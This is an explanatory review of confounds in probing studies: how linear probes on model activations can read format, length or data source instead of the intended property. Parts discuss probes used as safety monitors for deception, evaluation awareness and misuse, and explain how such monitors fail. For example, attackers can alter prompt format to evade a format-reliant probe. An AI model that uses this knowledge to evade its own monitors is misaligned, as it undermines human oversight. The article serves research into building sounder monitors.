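# Confounds in Probing Studies: Prompt Family, Model Family and Surface Covariates

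## What a probe measures and how a confound can mislead it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to predict a label. The technique spread in the second half of the 2010s, when researchers used it to test whether models of language contained grammatical information such as parts of speech. Many newer probes target properties that matter for safety, such as whether a language model (the kind of system behind assistants like ChatGPT and Claude) is lying or distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Probes are attractive as monitors because they take little compute to run and do not rely on the model's descriptions of itself.

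*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that take readings at many places in a network without disturbing it. Unlike a thermometer, whose scale has already been checked, a probe gets its scale from labelled examples, so its reading can reflect anything that correlates with the label in those examples.

### From text to activations

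A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically a few thousand entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a part called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. In a simplified version of the notation in Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, a layer that receives the vectors h computes

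h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

The vectors a model computes between its input and output are its activations, or hidden states. Each token has one at every layer, so a 32-layer model produces 6,400 of them for a 200-token prompt. To fit a probe, a researcher has to choose an extraction point, which consists of a layer, a place within that layer, and either a token position or a rule for averaging over positions. Many studies use the last token of the prompt because attention lets that position gather information from everything before it.

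Activations carry a lot of information about a text that is irrelevant to deception, such as its length, punctuation, layout and topic. A probe can also succeed on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small image classifier for handwritten digits before any training, its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. As they point out, layers add no new information about the input. But layers do rearrange the existing information, and some arrangements suit a linear classifier better than others.

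### How researchers fit and score a linear probe

Most probes are linear, and for a yes-or-no label the usual choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the predicted probability that the label is "yes". The product w·h multiplies each coordinate of h by its weight and adds up the results. We can think of w as a direction in activation space, and w·h measures how far along that direction an example lies. The function σ maps the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model's own weights do not change during fitting.

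With thousands of coordinates and perhaps a few hundred examples, a linear classifier can often fit even meaningless labels. Researchers therefore score probes on examples that were not used for fitting. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into five parts, fit on four, score on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. If near-copies of a prompt appear in both the fitting and test data, the probe can score well by recognising them, so *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which studies probes for errors in a prompt, holds out entire base problems with all their variants.

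Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly. It depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off and on how common each label is. For example, if 90% of examples are honest, a classifier that labels every example "honest" is 90% accurate. AUROC depends on neither. If every positive example is paired with every negative example, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the positive example gets the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks examples almost perfectly in reverse, so its scores still carry information.

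Testing a probe on held-out folds does not guard against a feature that accompanies the label throughout the dataset. Every fold contains the same regularity, so a probe that relies on it scores well on all of them. Shuffling the labels, a control that Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, detects probes that memorise, but it does not expose this confound. It breaks the label's link to the accompanying feature as well as its link to the property of interest.

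### What counts as a confound

Brain-imaging researchers encountered this difficulty first. They too train classifiers on large arrays of measurements, which come from scanners. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) counts a variable as a confound if the researcher is not mainly studying it, it is correlated with the target, and the classifier's input data contain information about it. This definition applies to language models with little change.

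Prompt length illustrates these conditions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) compared benchmark questions, with a median length of 248 characters, with real user prompts, with a median of 113. Length was a confound because it correlated with the label and activations encode it, but it was not the object of study. Devbunova then sampled user prompts to match the benchmark's length distribution. The activations presumably still encoded length after that, but length was no longer a confound because it no longer predicted the label.

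What counts as a confound also depends on the question. In a study that tries to decode schizophrenia from brain scans, substance abuse is a confound because it is more common among patients and affects grey matter. In a study of substance abuse, schizophrenia is the confound. Snoek and colleagues write that "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound". They add that confounds may not be a problem for someone who wants only accurate prediction. Any variable correlated with the target helps the prediction, provided that the correlation also holds in the population where the classifier will be used. Confounds become a problem when a researcher wants to identify what information the classifier uses.

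The best-known warning came from Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*. They scanned people following different task rules, and a standard decoding analysis appeared to find representations of the rules in prefrontal cortex. The result disappeared once they controlled for differences in reaction time between the rules. The confound was hard to see because average reaction time across the group did not differ between the rules. Some participants were slower with one rule and some with another, and the usual group test used the strength of each person's effect but ignored its direction, so opposite differences added up instead of cancelling.

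Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, replied that reaction time had a negligible effect on the decoding of rules in their own data. The two results are compatible, because a variable can meet the definition of a confound in one dataset and do little harm in another, so researchers have to measure its effect each time. According to Discover Magazine's account, *fMRI: More Voxels, More Problems?*, Todd and colleagues objected to the claim that a brain region represents some information, but not to the claim that activity there can predict behaviour.

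### Two directions with the same score

Suppose a researcher wants a probe to detect deception and collects data in which every deceptive example is a dialogue and every honest one is a multiple-choice answer. Suppose also that activations have only two coordinates, one encoding format (5 for dialogue, 0 for multiple choice) and the other encoding deception (1 for deceptive, 0 for honest).

| Example | In the fitting data? | Format coordinate | Deception coordinate | Fitted probe's score |
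|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive dialogue | Yes | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| Honest multiple choice | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest dialogue | No | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Deceptive multiple choice | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A probe that reads only the format coordinate and one that reads only the deception coordinate both separate the fitting data perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. More data of the same kind would never distinguish them.

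Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights learns a mixture of the two coordinates. Its direction is the one that joins the two clusters, (5, 1), because that separates them most widely for a given size of weights. The last column gives the resulting scores, up to a constant. Format dominates the scores because it varies more. On the two kinds of example that the researcher never collected, the probe ranks the honest dialogue far above the deceptive multiple-choice answer, so its AUROC is 0. Rescaling both coordinates to equal variance would only make the two tie, for an AUROC of 0.5.

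*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) sets up a real version of this situation. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted on those trials could be reading either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained by reward to play the game, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

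That second probe was fitted on about twice as many examples. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input. The ambiguity does not depend on either point. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu found two probes that were both perfect on held-out ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

Published datasets often have the same structure. Devbunova first fitted a probe for evaluation awareness in the common way, on benchmark questions against casual user prompts, and then had another model rewrite user prompts as benchmark-style questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as evaluation. A probe fitted on data with both formats under both labels classified only 7.2% of them as evaluation. The drop is strong evidence that the original probe relied on format, but weaker evidence that the new one detects evaluation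 context, because all the deployment prompts still came from one collection of user chats and all the evaluation prompts from other datasets. The new probe could therefore be using data source as a cue.

The system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, can also be a confound. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that several earlier lie-detection probes were trained on data in which the system prompt alone reveals the label, because it tells the model to be honest or to deceive.

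### Decoding, encoding and use

A high probe score can seem to support claims of different strength. Belinkov observes that researchers have interpreted good probe performance as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of a model's representations, often without defining these terms.

The weakest claim is that a probe can decode the label from the activations. A good score on held-out data shows this directly, at least for that kind of probe and that kind of data. The claim holds in the example above even if the probe uses only format.

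A stronger claim is that the activations encode the property itself rather than something that accompanies it. Let z be the property, c the confound and h the activations. Decoding requires that h carry information about z, or I(h; z) > 0. Encoding in the stronger sense requires that h still carry information about z once c is known, or I(h; z | c) > 0. In the made-up dataset, format already fixes the label, so I(h; z | c) is zero whatever the model represents. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) instead uses "encoding" for I(h; z) > 0, which a confound alone can produce.

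The strongest claim is that the model uses the property, so that changing it inside the network would change the model's behaviour. A probe's score cannot establish this, because researchers fit the probe after the model is trained and the probe is not part of the model's computation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for both brains and machines, in which information can be relevant to a system's goals and easy to read out without affecting its behaviour.

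Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, tested all three claims on a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Their probe predicted how much of the task remained with an R² of 0.95 (1.0 would be perfect). But its output hardly changed when they changed the object named in the instruction, say from a pear to an apple, so it apparently depended on the scene and not on the task. They refitted a probe at another layer, this time including swapped instructions labelled "no progress". This probe did respond to the swap, although its R² on ordinary data fell to 0.33. Even that response is not decisive, since a probe could fit those labels by detecting a mismatch between the instruction and the scene. Shifting the activations along the original probe's direction did not steer the robot as intended.

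### The tests

Researchers have several ways to find out which of these claims a score supports.

- A text-only baseline predicts the same label without access to the activations, as in *Before the Choice* (2026), where seven features of the text plus the model's observed choice gave an accuracy of 0.195 against the probe's 0.020.
- A held-out family test on prompts fits the probe on some templates, datasets or task types and scores it on one that played no part in the fitting, as *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) does with five prompt families in turn.
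- Residualisation uses regression to predict the activations from surface covariates such as length, and gives the probe only what is left over.
- A comparison of extraction points checks whether the result survives a change of layer, token or pooling rule, a choice that moved accuracy from about 93% to 99.2% in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026).
- A held-out family test on models asks whether a result found in some model families, such as Llama, also appears in one that had no part in the fitting, such as Qwen.

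All five concern what the activations carry, and the question of use needs causal tests, which alter the activations and watch the model's behaviour.

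## The main readings of a high probe score

Researchers draw four conclusions from a high probe score: that the activations encode the property, that the probe reads something correlated with the label, that the information is available but the model may not use it, or that the reason for the score does not matter as long as the probe predicts well. Some of these conclusions are compatible. A probe can read a confound and still predict well, and a model can encode a property without using it.

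### The activations encode the property

The best evidence for this reading comes from probes that beat simple predictors of the same label before the model has written anything. These probes use only the question, so their scores can't come from the answer's wording, as the score of a probe fitted to a finished answer might.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on activations from the last few tokens of the prompt to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics or programming problem. For comparison, they made the same predictions from the question's length and from a linear model on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give rare words more weight. On problems from a secondary school mathematics contest, the probe's estimates of the model's success rate had a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.64 with the measured rates,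 depending on the model. The correlations were 0.25 to 0.47 for TF-IDF and 0.19 to 0.30 for length.

The contest data also include a rating of how hard students found each problem. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the probe predicted the model's failures better than these ratings did, and Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models encode their own notion of difficulty. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the researchers fitted it to the model's own results. The probe also does not always beat simple baselines. For the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length predicted success at a single attempt on mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe.

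A second kind of evidence is transfer to new datasets. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a probe from trivia questions by subtracting the average activation for wrongly answered questions from the average for correctly answered ones. They compared it mainly with classifiers that used only text embeddings of the questions (vectors that summarise a text's meaning). The best of these classifiers did slightly better than the probe on trivia. On other datasets, the probe beat the best baseline, by 5 to 18 AUROC points on matching cities to countries and by 10 to 22 points on the birth years of notable people. They conclude that the activations contain "a genuine, transferable signal of self-competence".

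No method predicted success well on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, so the signal is not general. The successful transfers rule out features found only in the trivia dataset. They are weaker evidence against features that all the factual datasets share, such as how famous a person or place is, which would plausibly predict success on each.

Researchers can also remove confounds from the data in advance, but only the ones they think of. *Telling FIBS* (2026) presents a dataset of 163,016 transcripts for training lie detectors, from 28 families that differ in topic or format. The dataset has exactly balanced labels and controls for transcript length and number of messages.

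### The probe reads something bundled with the label

Researchers probing for a property such as deception tend to collect positive examples from one source and negative examples from another, and the two sources differ in many other ways. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, point out that when each type of reasoning comes from its own benchmark, the activations necessarily encode differences in vocabulary, prompt structure and formatting that coincide perfectly with the label. On this view, we should expect a high score whether or not the model represents the property.

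The bundled feature need not be a surface feature of the text. von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception on data where truth conflicts with one of three features that usually accompany it: how probable the model finds a statement, whether the statement complies with instructions, and whether it matches the beliefs of a character the model is playing. In the compliance test, for instance, the instructions ask for the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the wrong answer appears in square brackets and the right one in round brackets. Each probe failed at least one of the three tests.

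These failures are strong evidence that the probes at least partly track something other than truth, but they do not show that truth is missing from the activations. The same team fitted a new linear probe on elementary facts, including cases where the true answer breaks an instruction, and it passed all three tests. Because those cases address the compliance problem directly, passing the compliance test is less impressive than passing the other two.

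Their probability test also shows why text-only baselines cannot catch every confound. The probability a model assigns to a statement depends on the model's calculations, so a predictor that sees only the text may miss it.

### The information is available, but the model may not use it

Even if a probe reads exactly the right property, the model may not use that property. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation accesses.

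*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a mismatch between what a probe can decode and what affects the output in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, altering the vectors for image patches that contained objects changed the model's count, although a probe could decode the count from those vectors only weakly. In the final layers, the probe decoded the count accurately, but the vectors no longer influenced the answer. So a model can use information that a probe decodes only weakly, and a high score does not show that the model uses the information.

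Inspecting a probe's weights also does not show which features drive the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truth probe's direction down into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as combinations of simpler features. They found that the features most aligned with the probe did not necessarily drive the model's behaviour, and they argue that only intervening on the features can show which ones do.

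### For prediction, the source of the signal does not matter

People who build monitors have a more practical aim, which is to flag the right cases, whatever information the probe uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned probes from a diagnostic tool into active safety monitors, and *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) lists misuse, deception and prompt injection (instructions smuggled into text that a model processes) among the monitors' targets.

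This position is more often implicit in how people use probes than argued for outright, but Lugoloobi and colleagues' routing experiment illustrates its appeal. For each question, their system estimates every available model's chance of success, p, from that model's probe. It then picks the model with the highest value of

p − λc

where c is the model's cost on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much cost matters. On the MATH benchmark, the system matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. If the probes turned out to read nothing but vocabulary and length, the saving would be the same.

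The drawback of this position is that it supports no claim about the model's inner workings. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors for AI agents, accepts this limit, stating that if activations improve on what an observer could predict without them, the gain is "not evidence of privileged or causal state".

A probe used only for prediction should still be compared with other predictors. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared hallucination probes with the model's confidence in its own output. Confidence predicted hallucination as well as the probes or better at every model size above 410 million parameters. This narrows the role of probes to cases where a system must act before the model writes anything, for example by blocking an answer or looking up documents.

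The correlation also has to last. A probe that relies on format, like Devbunova's original probe for evaluation awareness, gives wrong results when ordinary users write in the format of a benchmark. The problem is harder for misuse monitors, because an attacker can change the format on purpose.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Control tasks, the best-known safeguard in the probing literature, address a different worry, that the probe has learned the task by itself. A flexible enough probe with enough data can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

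Their remedy is to give the probe a second task that has nothing to do with language. Suppose the real task is to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they draw a random label for each distinct word and keep it fixed, so that "run" might count as an adjective in every sentence. No rule connects words to these labels. The only way to succeed is to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

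selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model. An MLP probe here is a small neural network with one hidden layer.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

On layer 1, the MLP probe beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task but is far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is less informative about ELMo. Layer 1 gives slightly higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the layer 1 probe gets some of its accuracy from recognising individual words. Selectivity helps here with only one confound, word identity, which is the feature they built the control task around.

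Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction behind the method. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but the probe's average error, H_q(T | R), is never smaller than it. A researcher who picks a weaker probe for its selectivity therefore gets a worse estimate. In this framework, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since memorising words is part of knowing a language.

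Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that asking whether a representation encodes any property of the text is pointless if every word in every sentence gets its own unique vector. One can then in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so the representation contains exactly as much information about the label as the text does. They accept that a representation can make information easier to extract and suggest that researchers study this instead, but they think "ease of extraction" still needs a rigorous definition.

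They also propose a replacement for control tasks. They choose a function c that keeps only some trivial part of the representation, such as the identity of the word, and measure what the full representation adds:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = I(T; R | c(R))

This is the stronger sense of encoding from the previous section, I(h; z | c) > 0, with c(R) replacing the confound c.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a more practical problem. Control tasks should measure only the probe's capacity to memorise, so the score should not depend much on which activations the probe receives. But on the part-of-speech control task, a linear probe scored 48.75% on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and 35.76% on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. An MLP probe scored 69.58% and 45.71% respectively. So selectivity partly reflects how easily a probe can tell words apart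 in a given model.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) still use the measure in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, where they track it during training to see when concepts become decodable. They use it as Hewitt and Liang intended, to discount labels that a probe could have memorised.

### Why a probe that reads only format passes

In the earlier dataset, half the examples are deceptive dialogues and half are honest multiple-choice answers. A probe that uses only format scores 100% on held-out examples. If each prompt is given a random label and the probe is refitted, format no longer predicts the label, so held-out accuracy falls to about 50%. The selectivity is therefore 50 percentage points, the maximum for two equally common labels. A probe that detects deception itself would get the same result.

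Control tasks detect probes that succeed by memorising labels instead of learning a simple rule. This probe has not memorised anything, so it passes. The activations encode format, and a simple rule connects format to the label.

A researcher could instead assign one random label to all dialogues and another to all multiple-choice answers. The format probe would learn this task perfectly, so its selectivity would drop to zero. The same would be true of a probe that reads deception, because all the dialogues are deceptive. A researcher who found zero selectivity would therefore know that the dataset has a problem, but not which feature the probe reads.

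Label permutation fails for the same reason. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, refits the probe each time, and counts how often a shuffled version does as well as the real one. This tests whether activations and labels are unrelated, and the test correctly rejects that hypothesis in a confounded dataset. Sahoo and colleagues' probe for types of reasoning passed with p < 0.0002 after 5,000 shuffles, but they later concluded that it was detecting format.

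Brain studies disagree about how much a shuffled-label test shows. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports one probe that scored 0.836 on recordings of brain activity, against an average of 0.503 with shuffled labels. It treats this as evidence that the score depends on the labels, but explicitly not as evidence that the result is free of confounds. *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) goes further and concludes from shuffled labels that its predictions do not come from "artifact, memorization, or spurious correlations", though the test can support only the claim about memorisation.

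### Why linear classifiers pick up correlated features

One might hope that a probe would ignore format whenever the property alone is enough to get every answer right. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this hope can fail even under favourable conditions. Their result rests on these assumptions:

- The activations are fixed and centred on zero, and the coordinates for the property are separate from the coordinates for everything else.
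- The property's coordinates alone separate the two labels perfectly.
- Among the examples closest to the boundary of a classifier that uses only the property, the other coordinates also separate the labels.
- Training finds the classifier with the largest margin, meaning that the nearest example is as far from the boundary as possible. Under mild conditions, logistic regression approaches this solution on separable data if training continues indefinitely.

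Given these assumptions, the trained probe always puts some weight on the other coordinates.

A case with two coordinates, property first and format second, shows why. Let the positive examples be (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative examples (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the property coordinate always gives the right label, while the sign of the format coordinate is right only half the time, which is chance level. But format agrees with the label on the two examples nearest the boundary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

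If we start with a probe that reads only the property and tilt its direction towards format by an angle θ, the point (1, 1) is at distance cos θ + sin θ from the boundary and (3, −1) is at distance 3 cos θ − sin θ. The negative examples are at the same distances on the opposite side.

| Tilt towards format | Distance of (1, 1) | Distance of (3, −1) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
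| 10° | 1.16 | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 60° | 1.37 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The largest margin comes at 45°, where the probe weights property and format equally. The proof uses the same reasoning. A small tilt moves the nearest examples further from the boundary, because it adds distance in proportion to θ while cos θ falls by only about θ²/2. Examples further away lose some distance but stay far enough from the boundary that the margin doesn't shrink.

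All the probes in the table classify the four examples correctly, so accuracy on such data doesn't distinguish them. They differ on new examples, such as a positive example at (0.5, −1), which has the property weakly and has the "wrong" format. The probe that reads only the property classifies this example correctly, but the probe with the largest margin does not.

The lemma shows that the weight on format is not zero but does not give its size, and it assumes that activations divide more neatly than they really do. Kumar and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect can matter in practice. They took a classifier that detects whether one sentence contradicts another and had been trained not to rely on negation words such as "nobody". They then fitted probes for negation and repeatedly erased the directions they found. If the probes had detected only negation, this should not have affected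 the classifier. Instead, its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probes' training data, but not when they were uncorrelated.

The lemma supports the suspicion that probes rely on confounds. But in the example, the probe relies on format even though the activations encode the property perfectly. Evidence that a probe uses a confound is therefore not evidence that the activations lack the property.

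### Where the readings part

A high probe score can mean that the activations encode the property or that the probe relies on a confound. Researchers can try to distinguish the two by testing the probe on examples where the property and the confound do not occur together. If the deceptive training examples were dialogues and the honest ones were multiple-choice answers, for instance, they can test it on deceptive multiple-choice answers and honest dialogues. They can also check whether the activations predict anything that the text's measurable features do not. The results depend on which rival features researchers think to test, and some of those, such as the probability the model assigns to a statement, are not visible in the text.

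Whether the model uses the information is a separate question. It stays open however those comparisons come out.

Someone who only wants predictions needs the correlation to hold where the probe is deployed, including when users have a reason to break it. It therefore still matters which feature the probe relies on, because a builder who doesn't know this will find it hard to say which changes in the data would make the probe fail.

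## How much can be predicted from the text alone

If a text-only baseline, which has no access to the activations, does as well as a probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has computed anything beyond what can be predicted from the wording. If the probe does better, the activations contain information that this baseline could not get from the text.

Activations can contain no more information about a label than the text does, as Pimentel and colleagues point out, but a language model can make that information easier to extract. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as the readable version but is no use to someone without the key. The paper therefore measures usable information, which is what predictors of a given type, such as linear classifiers, can extract.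 Researchers can measure the language model's contribution against a text-only baseline, so the result depends on how much that baseline can extract from the text.

### The same analysis on different inputs

The most general statement of this method comes from brain imaging. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) recommends also running the exact analysis planned for the brain data on experimental design variables (such as trial order), control measurements (such as reaction times) and random numbers.

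Their worked example shows why the analysis has to stay the same. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in runs 1 and 2, and B in runs 3 and 4. Suppose the brain signal depends only on trial order and measures 10 on the first trial of each run and 20 on the second. Both conditions then average 15, so a t-test, which compares averages, correctly finds no difference.

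A classifier fitted on three runs and tested on the fourth gets 0% accuracy instead of the expected 50%. When run 1 is the test run, A comes second in two of the three other runs, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. But in run 1, A comes first and has the low value. The same reversal happens when each of the other runs is the test run.

A t-test on reaction times with the same pattern would not detect the problem. If the researcher gives the classifier the trial number (1 or 2) in place of the brain signal, accuracy is again 0%, which suggests that trial order is the cause. Testing on two runs at a time, one with each order, brings accuracy back to 50%.

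For a probe, the design variables are features of the prompt. A classifier trained on these features should use the same folds as the probe trained on activations, and should be the same kind of classifier. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for probes that detect unsafe prompts, using logistic regression on word counts instead of activations.

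How well a text-only baseline performs also depends on how much training data it has. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A baseline trained on too little data makes the probe look better than it is.

### From prompt length to sentence embeddings

Text-only baselines differ in how much of the text they use.

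| Baseline | What it uses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or majority class | How common each label is | Everything about the individual text |
| Metadata | Source, topic or category | Differences between texts in one category |
| Surface statistics | Length, digits, commas, capital letters | Which words appear |
| TF-IDF | Which words appear and how often | Word order |
| N-grams | Short runs of adjacent words or characters | Relations between distant words |
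| Averaged input embeddings | The probed model's own token vectors, before its first layer | Word order and context |
| Sentence embeddings | A vector for the whole text from a separate model | Whatever that model leaves out |

In its basic form, TF-IDF gives a word the weight

(number of times the word appears in this text) × ln(N / n)

where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. In a set of 1,000 prompts, a word that appears twice in a prompt gets a weight of 9.2 if 10 prompts contain it, but only 0.2 if 900 do. The classifier then learns how strongly each word counts for or against the label.

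Word counts are a strong baseline for a linear probe because activations encode the words in the text. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear classifiers can identify the input token from its activation very accurately in the earliest layers. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, TF-IDF classifiers, which use weighted word counts, had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Sentiment is harder for them because it can depend on how words combine, as when "not bad" is used as praise.

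The choice of baseline can reverse a study's conclusion. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) fitted probes to 22 models to predict how strong the evidence behind a medical claim is, on a four-level scale. The median AUROC was 0.718, about 11 points better than a classifier that used the claim's length, its hedging words and how common its words are, but a TF-IDF classifier scored 0.789. Most claims with the lowest grade came from a single database, so the wording could reveal the grade by revealing the source.

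The emotion probe in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) did better against such baselines. A probe on layer 11 was 63.6% accurate, compared with 54.6% for TF-IDF, 54.5% for a probe on the input embeddings, and 10% for chance. The words alone accounted for most of the probe's accuracy, and the model's layers added about nine points.

An average can also hide cases where text alone predicts better. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes that identify steps in a model's written reasoning beat the strongest text-only classifier overall in all three models. But the text-only classifier did slightly better on decomposition, where the model breaks a problem into parts, because models introduce this step with stock phrases.

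*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe's best score exceeds that of the strongest baseline. This rule is a sensible minimum, but it favours the probe if researchers pick the best of many layers on the same data they use for scoring. It also can't rule out that the probe relies on a text cue that none of the baselines could detect.

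### Predicting the length of an answer

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) asked whether a linear probe can predict the length of a model's answer from the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B on the GSM8K word problems, they compared the probe with ridge regression (linear regression that penalizes large weights) on features of the prompt.

| Predictor | Average error in tokens |
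|---|---|
| Constant (the median length) | 58.7 |
| Prompt length | 52.4 |
| TF-IDF | 52.0 |
| Prompt length and TF-IDF | 50.5 |
| Probe | 42.3 |

Simple surface features of the prompt reduce the error by 8.2 tokens and the probe reduces it by 16.4, so these features account for half of the probe's apparent success.

No predictor that uses only the prompt could bring the error to zero, because the model's output is partly random. When Merzouk and colleagues had the model answer each question ten times, an answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. If that is taken as the lowest achievable error, the probe achieves 69% of the possible improvement over predicting a constant length, and the surface features achieve 34%.

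The probe's remaining advantage has at least two possible explanations. The activations may encode the model's estimate of how much it will write, or they may encode something about the problem that word counts miss, such as the number of calculations it requires, which a better text-only predictor could also capture.

In another of their tasks, the prompt asks the model to count down from some number to zero. Predicting a constant length gives an average error of 150.2 tokens, compared with 5.3 for the probe. But a simple rule that reads the number in the prompt should also do very well, so beating a constant is a weak test here. Merzouk and colleagues ran the surface-feature baseline only for Llama on GSM8K. For their other combinations of model and dataset, they compared the prompt-end probe only with a constant.

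### Queries with misleading wording

If a probe and a word counter use the same cues, misleading cues should hurt both equally. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested this with probes that predict three things about a request to an AI system with access to tools: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it involves changing something in the world, such as making a booking. Joint accuracy is the share of requests for which all three predictions are right.

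The probes and the baselines were fitted on the same 1,600 queries, then tested on 920 ordinary queries and 220 whose wording suggests a wrong answer. One of the 220 states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a live inventory search, but the answer is in the query.

| Predictor | Joint accuracy, ordinary queries (%) | Joint accuracy, misleading queries (%) |
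|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 94.02 | 60.45 |
| Bag of words (TF-IDF on words and word pairs) | 83.26 | 38.64 |
| N-grams, including runs of characters | 85.98 | 35.91 |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13 | 37.27 |

The probe's lead over the best baseline grows from 8 points to 22. Probes on three other models scored between 58.18% and 62.27% on the misleading queries, so the result does not depend on Llama. These results are good evidence that the probes use more than the cues available to these baselines. But the Llama probe lost 34 points, so misleading words affect it too.

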